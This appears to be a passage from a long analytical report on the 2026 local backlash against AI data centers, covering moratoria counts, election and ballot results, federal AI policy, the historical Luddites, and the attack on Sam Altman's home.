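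Other compilers reached very different totals. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, counted bans and moratoria since 2023, the vast majority of them from 2026. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) covers places that had passed a ban or moratorium by October. The highest total, reported by Adhikari (2026) in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, came from GatherGov, a company that searches the records of local government meetings. The lowest came from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank whose July report S&P Global cites. The newsletter Interconnected keeps a public list of active moratoria.

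| Source | Month in 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnected | April | 55 |
| Bommarito | April | 222 |
| Chang | June | More than 300 |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | July | 54 |
| Interconnected | About August | 183 |
| Adhikari | September | 632 |
| ABC 10 News San Diego | October | Nearly 500 |

The Bipartisan Policy Center's count of 54 looks much too low, since Bommarito had listed 34 in Michigan alone three months earlier, though some were still proposals. Interconnected's figures are better evidence of growth than any comparison between lists, because the same team compiled both. Its total more than tripled in about four months, although some of the increase could come from more thorough searching. The count rose similarly in Georgia, where Bommarito found 24 moratoria in April and a Georgia Tech tracker had almost 40 by August, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have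 tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

All these lists miss places that restrict data centers in other ways. Virginia's courts have ruled that counties have no power to freeze applications, so Loudoun County, the world's largest data center market, instead made each new data center apply for special approval. The lists also weight a county where no developer has shown interest the same as one with a huge project pending. Tilton (2026) found in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* that two-thirds of new facilities are going to places outside metropolitan areas, where bans are less common.

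### Indiana's moratoria

Bommarito's companion list, *Indiana Moratoria* (2026), describes 11 county moratoria through April 2026, five from 2025 and six from 2026. It links only two of them to a specific data center the pause might affect. Fulton County acted after a company proposed a 500-megawatt site near Akron, and White County acted because of the project near Wolcott.

Most of the other counties wanted rules ready before anyone applied. DeKalb County's officials worried that a developer could gain the right to build under the old rules by filing early. In Putnam and Dearborn counties, the concerns began with solar farms and officials included data centers in a wider pause, so these two counties can hardly be counted as part of a revolt against AI.

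White County's moratorium began on October 20, 2025, and was due to last six months. By February the county had replaced it with permanent zoning standards, including rules on water, noise and emergency response. Opponents of the Wolcott project had won these standards, but the project survived. The moratorium could not undo the rezoning, and a 2025 Indiana law stops counties from applying a moratorium to applications already filed.

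A project can also get around a county moratorium if a city annexes its site. Shelby County paused applications in February 2026, but only for land outside city limits. The city of Shelbyville annexed and rezoned the site of a separate project by the developer Prologis, and the project went ahead.

The 11 counties are about an eighth of Indiana's 92. Cassel counts more than half of the state's counties as restricting data centers in some way, so moratoria are only a small part of what local officials have done.

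### Blocked and delayed projects

The best-known figures on stopped projects come from the research firm Data Center Watch. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years. The firm's *Q1 2026* (2026) reported at least 75 such projects worth about $130 billion in three months, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 that quarter, according to Fortune (2026).

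These totals combine cancelled projects with late ones, so a $10 billion campus that opens a year late can count in full. In February 2026 the energy research firm Sightline Climate had only nine cancellations in its database, and most of the other troubled projects were delayed, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline expected 30% to 50% of that year's planned projects to be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as causes of delay alongside local opposition.

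The research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and found a much smaller effect. It expected moratoria to delay only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That is 11% of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoria and 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. Most moratoria applied to a different site, came after the permit, or would expire before construction was due to start. The estimate leaves out a pause by Texas regulators, which could have a large effect because so much is being built there.

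SemiAnalysis and Data Center Watch partly measure different things. A data center that opens in 2027 usually had its permits well before the wave of moratoria. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports that more than 24 gigawatts of capacity due that year is already in an advanced stage of construction. Opposition could have a larger effect on projects planned for 2028 or later, including those that developers decide not to propose. Both firms sell their detailed data, so outsiders can't easily check either estimate.

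Developers have dropped some projects. In Howell Township, Michigan, a developer withdrew its rezoning request for a $1 billion campus backed by Meta after the township passed a six-month moratorium. In Virginia, protests and lawsuits led Quality Technology Services to abandon its plan for 2,100 acres near the Manassas battlefield.

### Elections from March to June

The first widely reported defeat came in Stokes County, North Carolina, on March 3. Almost two months earlier, the county commissioners had approved a massive data center in Walnut Cove. Republican primary voters rejected both incumbents, and Rick Morris, who had voted for the project, came last of eight candidates (Laissle, 2026, *Data center approval looms over Stokes County primary results*).

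The voter guide Branch lists 4,560 votes for the front-runner, which Stokes County GOP (2026) puts at 25.4% of the total. Morris's 1,408 votes were therefore about 8%, and because each voter could choose three candidates, fewer than one voter in four can have chosen him. Turnout was 24%, compared with the 19.5% of registered voters statewide reported by Carolina Public Press (2026). The same voters gave the incumbent sheriff 77%, so they were not angry with everyone in office. But WFDD (2026) reported that several state legislators, including a Democrat who had backed closer cooperation with immigration authorities, also lost primaries that day over unrelated issues.

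The city council in Festus, Missouri, a city of 12,000, voted six to two on March 30 to approve an agreement for a $6 billion data center. Eight days later, all four members up for reelection lost, none with more than 35% of the vote. Turnout rose from 920 the year before to 2,126, according to The Leader's *Jefferson County voters pass property tax freeze; Arnold, Festus incumbents ousted*.

Brian Wehner, who lost with 20% of the vote, had voted against the agreement, though he had supported earlier steps toward it. Voters may not have known how he voted, or they may have been angry about more than the data center. KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026) reports that the winners said secrecy was a major issue, a complaint close to Bart Snyder's about non-disclosure agreements in Wolcott. Opponents had obtained records in which city officials called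 them "uneducated". This suggests that the way officials handled an unpopular project made it much worse for them.

Two incumbents also lost in neighboring Arnold, which had just received a scathing state audit, so the Festus result looks a little less unusual. But voters in Independence, on the other side of Missouri, removed council members who had supported tax breaks for a data center, according to KBIA (2026).

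Oldham County, Kentucky, had already blocked a proposed data center when it held its primaries in May. Rob Houchens, a business owner who had led the fight, won the Republican primary for judge-executive, the county's top elected office. Kevin Woosley, a member of the county's governing court who had led the effort to pass a moratorium, won renomination with 82% of the vote. Of the two members who had voted against the moratorium, each in office for two decades, one lost and the other barely won. WKMS's *The fight over data centers was front and center* reports mixed results in other counties. In Mason County, an organizer against a $1 billion data center tied for second in the judge-executive primary, losing to a candidate who had mostly avoided the subject.

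In Utah's June primary, two Box Elder County commissioners lost after voting for resolutions that let the enormous Stratos data center project proceed. Stuart Adams, president of the state Senate, also lost. He had helped the project as head of a state development authority. No sitting Senate president or House speaker in modern Utah had lost a reelection primary before, according to KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers*. But Adams had also faced a backlash over claims that he influenced a new law inspired by a relative's criminal case, and analysts mentioned fights over redistricting and public unions. They thought Adams was already a weak candidate and the data center was the deciding factor.

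### Southeastern Wyoming

Opposing data centers did not appear to help candidates in Wyoming's August 18 primary. Developers may build 40 to 70 data centers in the state's southeast, and candidates around Cheyenne argued about them throughout the campaign. WyoFile (2026) found that none of the top two finishers in three city council races was expressly against data centers, while several candidates who wanted a moratorium lost. Four Republican legislators who opposed data centers or wanted tighter rules lost their seats. Larry Wolfe, a city councilman who was not running again, could not name a race in which opposing data centers had helped a candidate.

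In Wyoming, two candidates for governor who promised a moratorium lost the Republican nomination. But Chuck Gray, who railed against AI and data centers, won the party's nomination for the state's only seat in the US House.

Timing may partly explain the difference from Festus. The Festus council had voted eight days before the election, so residents could punish a recent decision, while the candidates in Cheyenne were arguing about future policy. The region is also used to large energy projects, and voters in Laramie County, which includes Cheyenne, approved 13 of 14 local sales tax proposals on the same day.

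### Why a defeat does not prove its cause

Only about a third of voters took part in Box Elder County, and one of the winners was surprised that turnout wasn't higher. When few people vote, a small angry group can decide a local race, so the result is valid but is weak evidence of what most residents think.

National reporters also have more reason to write about an upset than about an official who approved a data center and kept the job. If 200 such officials ran for reelection in 2026 and 15% lost, which might be no more than usual, reporters would still have 30 defeats to choose from. A fair test would compare the share of defeats among all officials who voted for a data center with the share among all who voted against one. Nobody seems to have done this nationally. Oldham County comes closest, since its incumbents' results lined up with their votes on the moratorium, but three politicians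 are a very small sample. In White County, Indiana, the precincts nearest to the site turned heavily against one candidate, but they didn't decide the race.

Lee Perry, one of the defeated Box Elder commissioners, told the Salt Lake Tribune that he had lost because of his vote on the data center. Perry knew the county and had talked to its voters, but the explanation also suited him, since he said he wouldn't vote differently and blamed the state for forcing the project on the county. The margins still make it believable. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder data center campus claims two casualties* reported that Perry lost 54% to 46% and his colleague Boyd Bingham lost 52% to 48%. Perry would have won if a little over 4% of voters had switched to him, and Bingham needed only about 2%. Bingham offered no explanation in his concession.

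John Black, the mayor who lost to Houchens in Oldham County, accused the opponents of winning with "lies" and scare tactics, so he seems to have agreed that the campaign over the data center hurt him. In Stokes County, one voter said the incumbents lost "100% because of that." Perry's statement is better evidence than either of these, but the best evidence may be the turnout surge in Festus eight days after the vote, because people who had not voted the year before evidently had a reason to come.

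### The ballot measures of November 3

Ballot measures avoid many of these problems, because voters judge a policy without also judging a politician. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026), and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Ballotpedia counted 47 measures decided in 2026 through November 4, and 46 of them ended in support for tighter control, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

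The measures varied in force. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 in Ohio. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Piqua and several other places banned all data centers. Illinois had seven measures, some of which were nonbinding advisory questions.

Low turnout can't explain these results, since the votes took place on the day of a national election. But the 41 places were not a random sample, because measures usually reach the ballot through local organizing, which happens where opposition is strong. Two states also accounted for 28 of the 41. The results show that opponents win nearly everywhere they can force a vote, but towns that never held one might have decided differently.

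People's reasons for opposing data centers overlap with the shared grievance. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about utility costs and pollution. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in Texas, told Ruddock for *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) that the people closing schools for lack of money "are also giving billions to data centers." Joshua Spears, a write-in candidate in Greenup County, Kentucky, complained of secret decisions and wrote that "working families have been handed the bill." Nobody quoted in the Times report put the economic complaint so directly.

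Six days after the election, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted unanimously to extend its moratorium to June 2027.

### Whether AI moved votes in the midterms

Several prominent Democrats who campaigned on data centers won. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers." In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had demanded a moratorium. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins that year, so all three might have won without mentioning data centers.

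The law firm WilmerHale wrote in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits polls from early in the year, in which few voters ranked AI among their main concerns.

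### Whether Washington protects the industry

The critics believe people in Washington, above all Trump, are protecting AI companies. Their strongest evidence is the attempt to override state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House framework asked Congress for a federal law that would override some of them. Congress had not passed a broad federal AI law to replace the state laws that would be overridden.

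A federal override of state AI rules matters less to some of the critics than they may think. In his December order, Trump told his staff to draft a law overriding those rules, except those on child safety and most of those on data centers. WKMS describes the administration as opposed to local and state regulation of data centers, yet hundreds of local moratoria passed in 2026 and the federal government didn't stop them. State governments are often the bigger obstacle for people like the Snyders. West Virginia banned local moratoria on data centers in 2025, and Pennsylvania and Virginia don't allow local moratoria at all. The Gardners' complaint depends on copyright, which is already federal law. An override would mainly affect state rules on AI models, such as New York's RAISE Act.

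The administration argues that 50 sets of state rules would burden companies, especially small ones that can't afford many lawyers, and slow the country down in its competition with China. The burden on companies is a reasonable argument for a single national standard. But it doesn't explain why Trump abandoned an order on reviewing AI models in May, the same month that Bannon and his allies asked for mandatory testing. A federal order would have applied across the country, so it would not have added to the differences between states. Competition with China is a better explanation, if the White House feared that reviews would delay American models.

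Trump's statements in the fall moved back and forth:

- On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026).
- On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported that month.
- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026).
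- On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

By November, Trump accepted that AI carried risks but still rejected strong rules. The four statements were almost entirely about catastrophe and national security. None dealt with who gets the money or who pays for electricity, although the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March did address electricity costs.

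The idea that Trump is simply doing what AI companies want has become harder to defend. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to suit themselves. That is a fair worry about a plan from Anthropic. But the companies disagree with one another. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps fund, wants the light federal rules that the White House prefers.

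### The bills before Congress

In September, the House almost unanimously passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, the bill closest to the critics' worries about cost. PauseAI US supports the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on safety.

Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and it did not reassure critics who suspect that AI companies write their own rules.

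Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Senator Ed Markey predicted that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", and WilmerHale also expects hearings. Sanders said in April that Congress had hardly discussed AI, but that is likely to change. Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. The House vote on electricity costs easily exceeded two-thirds, but no bill on the safety of AI models has yet come close to that.

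## The Luddite label and the historical Luddites

Around the time New York's legislature was working on its pause on data centers, the tech investor David Friedberg, who advises the White House, called the fear of AI unemployment "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day" on the business podcast *All-In*, according to NPR's *Get with the times*. "Disproven" is too strong, because although total employment had held up, employment of young people in exposed office jobs had fallen. Friedberg's label would also apply to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who warned early in the AI boom that the technology put jobs at risk.

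### Luddite, doomer and NIMBY

Calling someone a Luddite implies that they are ignorant. An essay from the Rochester Institute of Technology lists basic truths that a Luddite supposedly fails to grasp, including that nobody can stop innovation and that slowing it down helps China. "Doomer" implies paranoia about human extinction. "NIMBY" (not in my backyard) implies selfishness, since a NIMBY would accept the same building in somebody else's town.

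These names don't go together well, because a doomer thinks AI is enormously powerful, while a NIMBY may have no opinion about it. Sandy Bahr, who directs the Sierra Club's Grand Canyon Chapter in Arizona, told the Times that people had called her a lot of things over the years, "but doomers is a new one", according to the Miami Herald copy. The word suits PauseAI better, because extinction is its main concern, though its members would reject the suggestion of paranoia. A headline on Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) also used "AI doomer" for the suspect in an attempted murder, so readers can learn very little about either him or Bahr from the word.

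### What the Luddites broke and what they spared

The Luddites were English textile workers in three regions who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. They had different trades and different complaints.

The movement began in Nottinghamshire and spread to Leicestershire and Derbyshire, where framework knitters made stockings and lace on hand-operated frames. The stocking frame was more than 200 years old by then. The knitters objected to falling pay, to employers who hired people without an apprenticeship, and to "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn together from pieces of wide knitted cloth. Cut-ups fell apart easily, and knitters blamed them for ruining the trade's reputation. At night, bands of men broke the frames of employers who underpaid or made cut-ups, but often spared those of employers who paid the agreed rates.

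Breaking frames made sense because employers usually owned them. *The machine breakers*, by the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), cites an 1814 letter from Nottingham's town clerk about a strike against J. and George Ray, where most knitters owned their frames and could hurt the firm just by stopping work. Most other firms rented frames to their knitters, which gave the firms control over their workers. The knitters also worked in scattered villages and had no strike fund. Employers could therefore replace strikers easily, but the replacements couldn't work on broken frames.

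In Yorkshire, the Luddites were mainly croppers, highly skilled men who raised the nap of woolen cloth and trimmed it with heavy hand shears. Gig mills and shearing frames did the same work with far fewer people. In April 1812, croppers and others attacked Rawfolds Mill, where armed defenders fatally wounded two of them. Later that month, gunmen killed William Horsfall, who owned another mill. In Lancashire, crowds attacked factories that used power looms and burned down a mill at Westhoughton.

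Popular accounts tend to merge these disputes. NPR describes the Nottingham workers as rebelling against new automated looms, but Hobsbawm writes that the movement in that region was not directed against new machinery at all.

Ned Ludd, whose name the machine breakers used, probably never existed. In 1811 a Nottingham newspaper described him as an apprentice who had smashed his knitting frame with a hammer. The next year, framework knitters signed a declaration "by order of King Ludd." Kevin Binfield, who edited an anthology of the Luddites' writings, told NPR that the Luddites had no leader but that a mysterious one was more threatening.

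The workers had tried legal means too. Croppers asked Parliament to enforce old laws that restricted gig mills and protected apprenticeship, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. In 1812 the knitters won support in the House of Commons for a bill against abuses in their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it.

### Troops and executions

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in Portugal and Spain in 1808, as Hobsbawm notes. In March 1812, Parliament made breaking stocking and lace frames punishable by death. The maximum penalty had previously been 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. Lord Byron had attacked the bill in his first speech in the Lords.

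In January 1813, the authorities in York hanged 17 men. Three had been convicted of murdering Horsfall, and the others of attacking Rawfolds Mill or of robbery, often for weapons or money. The authorities in Lancaster and Chester had already hanged about ten people in 1812, some for food riots. The hangings therefore punished wider unrest, not just frame-breaking. Luddism largely collapsed after the York trials, though smaller outbreaks continued until 1817.

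### Hobsbawm, Thompson and Merchant

Hobsbawm showed that workers had been wrecking machines for a century or more before the Luddites, sometimes with success, and called the practice "collective bargaining by riot". In the 1740s, for example, coal miners in Northumberland burned pit machinery and won a sizeable raise. *Machine-Breaking in England and France* describes how the later historian George Rudé took up the idea and stressed the traditional values that such crowds were defending.

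Hobsbawm distinguished this kind of bargaining from real hostility to labor-saving machines, which he thought was weaker and more selective than people assume. Machine breakers in Lancashire in 1778–80 spared spinning machines with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home, and destroyed larger ones suitable only for factories. Printers put up little resistance to power presses after 1815, but fought later typesetting machines that threatened their position.

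The historian E. P. Thompson was more interested in how the workers understood their own lives. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), he set out to rescue the "Luddite cropper" and others from "the enormous condescension of posterity." Thompson conceded that their hostility to the new industry may have been backward-looking and their conspiracies foolhardy. But he argued that historians should not judge people only by whether later events proved them right. He also took seriously the possibility that some Luddites wanted a revolution, which other historians have doubted.

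Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote *Blood in the Machine* and calls himself a Luddite, connects the Luddites most directly with the present. He told NPR that real Luddites oppose "technology being used to exploit people", and that prosecutors portrayed them as misguided vandals. He said business interests then found the insult useful because nobody wants to be associated with a loser.

All three sympathized with the Luddites, and Merchant's version is a little too simple. It fits the Nottinghamshire knitters, who used frames every day and objected to how employers ran the trade, better than the Yorkshire croppers, who wanted the shearing frames gone and had good reason to. The popular claim that the Luddites weren't against machines is therefore only partly true.

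### How long higher living standards took

Economists usually reply that mechanization eventually made almost everyone richer. Machines let each worker produce more, which made goods such as cloth much cheaper and in time allowed employers to raise wages. By 1900, British workers were far better off than their great-grandparents.

But wages took a long time to catch up. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for prices) rose only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose another 90% and real wages rose 123%. Some historians think wages began to improve earlier, around 1820. By Allen's figures, a cropper who was 25 in 1812 would have been 53 before the gains reached workers in general.

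By then there was little cropping left to do. Handloom cotton weavers fared badly too, and their pay fell by more than half between 1805 and the 1830s. Factory owners made large profits in these years, and buyers of cotton cloth gained from lower prices. Many of the new factory jobs went to women and children, at lower wages than skilled men had earned.

The hardship had causes besides machinery. War with France disrupted trade, and bad harvests made bread expensive in 1811 and 1812. But the economist David Ricardo, who had once thought that machines benefited everyone, concluded in 1821 that they could harm workers. The economists are right that the Luddites' grandchildren benefited, but the gains came too late for the Luddites themselves. Their reply also doesn't establish how long a similar delay would last with AI, or whether wages would catch up at all.

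### How the AI critics compare

The Luddites and today's AI critics both complained that owners took the gains from a new way of working while other people were harmed. On the historians' account, the critics who tell the Times they are not Luddites therefore have more in common with the original Luddites than they may realize. The two groups differ more in their aims, their methods and what they stand to lose.

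The Gardners are probably the closest match to the historical Luddites. Musicians who complain about cheap AI songs resemble knitters who complained about cut-ups, since both see poor imitations undercutting skilled work. The musicians have an additional complaint, because AI was trained by copying musicians' work, whereas the stocking frame was not made by copying the knitters' stockings. The Gardners' organization, PauseAI US, also goes further than the Nottinghamshire Luddites did. It wants to halt work on the most capable AI, while the knitters mainly wanted better terms for using machines they already had.

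Bart Snyder has more in common with an aristocratic traveler whom Thompson quotes. In 1792 the traveler came upon a new cotton mill at Aysgarth, in the Yorkshire Dales, and complained that its stream had "drawn off half the water of the falls". He also disliked the noise and resented people who got rich quickly from trade: "woe to us men of middling income". All three complaints would be familiar in Wolcott. But the traveler feared the mill's workers as much as its owners, and nothing Snyder has said suggests the same of him.

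Michael Grayston's worry about AI companions has little to do with either. The Intel researcher Genevieve Bell, mentioned in a Harvard Gazette interview (2026), says moral panics arise when technologies change people's relationship to time, space and each other. AI companions clearly change people's relationship to each other. Whether Grayston's concern is a panic depends on the evidence about heavy use, which is still mostly correlational.

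The AI critics have far better legal options than the Luddites had. Most Luddites could not vote, and Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799 and 1800. The critics can vote, sue, petition and put measures on the ballot, so they have much less excuse for destroying property.

They also come from a wider range of classes. Most Luddites were skilled workers whose own pay or trade was at risk. Snyder owns land and could afford a lawsuit, and Mickle does not report that any of the five newcomers has lost work to AI. But the Luddites did have supporters in other classes. Wool manufacturers in Rossendale, Lancashire, passed resolutions against power looms years before workers smashed the looms. During farm riots in 1830, some farmers left their threshing machines in the open for the crowd to destroy.

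### Opponents who accept the name

Some people who are uneasy about AI call themselves Luddites. A group of young New Yorkers named themselves the Luddite Club, according to Northeastern Global News' *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intellgience?* (2026). NPR reports that similar clubs are spreading on college campuses, where students who grew up with smartphones are giving them up, often because of what social media does to mental health. These students' complaint is closer to Grayston's than to the knitters'.

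In June 2026, anonymous activists in New York organized a festival called the Summer of Ludd, which banned social media at its events. It ran through July 5 and included a play about the Luddites and a conference on AI's ties to the military and surveillance, Quartz reported.

Others use the name to make an argument about work and power. *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance* (Nichols, 2026) presents the textile workers as people who wanted to stay human in a machine age. The feature, published in The Nation, also quotes the artist Molly Crabapple, who helped organize a 2023 letter against AI illustrations in publishing. She said bosses had "concocted" the stereotype of the stupid machine-smasher.

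Three education researchers, Charles Logan, T. Philip Nichols and Antero Garcia, want teachers to learn from the Luddites. They argue that AI grading and lesson planning won't give teachers more free time, because schools will expect more of them and the software will need managing. NEPC's *Lessons From Luddites* (2026) quotes them as saying that, both in the Luddites' time and now, "the primary beneficiaries of automation are those who profit from it". This is close to the shared grievance, but the researchers welcome the Luddite label, which many of the critics reject. They recommend asking awkward questions at training sessions, writing opinion pieces and refusing to use grading software, none of which involves breaking machines.

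### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. The fire burned the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. Villalobos (2026), an FBI agent, alleges in *Criminal Complaint* that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. About 80 minutes later, according to the complaint, Moreno-Gama struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with kerosene, a lighter and incendiary devices.

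He was also carrying a document he had apparently written. It included the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, a discussion of "our impending extinction" and a letter to Altman in case he survived.

Moreno-Gama faces state and federal prosecutions. The state charges include attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, with penalties from 19 years to life in prison, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The original federal charges were attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs in federal law. Prosecutors will treat the case as domestic terrorism if they find he meant to change public policy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related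 To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. Police suspected he might have had help, and in June they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. In July, Ward said that the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis, but that the defense was not then asking for treatment in place of prosecution. A judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

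Organized critics condemned the attack at once. The head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, that moderators had once warned him about an ambiguous message, and that he had never held a role or attended an event. Another group, Stop AI, said he had asked on its forum whether talk of violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the answer was yes. Both accounts come from the groups themselves, which had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him.

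In *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, Duffy reported that some people online called the attack justified or the attacker a hero. She also reported that three days earlier, someone had fired shots into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman, and left a "no data centers" note after officials approved a data center in his district. The Gibson shooting is more relevant to local data center disputes than the attack on Altman, because it was apparently meant to intimidate an official over a data center.

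The attack also started an argument about what critics should say. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at the company, objected to lumping all critics together as doomers, though he softened his view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full. Lehane has a point that words can influence unstable people. But a rule against alarming statements would also have stopped Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from telling Congress that AI could go "quite wrong".

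One attack is poor evidence about a movement. About half of American adults, well over 100 million people, are more concerned than excited about AI, and almost any group that large includes a few people capable of violence. To show that opposition to AI makes people more violent, researchers would have to compare the rate of attacks among AI's opponents with the rate among people equally angry about something else. Moreno-Gama's alleged motive was also fear of extinction, while most people at a county zoning meeting come to discuss other concerns.

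Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told Duffy that it is "not unusual" for a movement to produce a radical flank, and that extremists can make moderates look more credible. PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama and stopped deleting his messages once it realized investigators might need them. The Luddites' violence, by contrast, was organized, and their neighbors protected them. According to Hobsbawm, nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite, although plenty of small employers must have known who had broken their frames.
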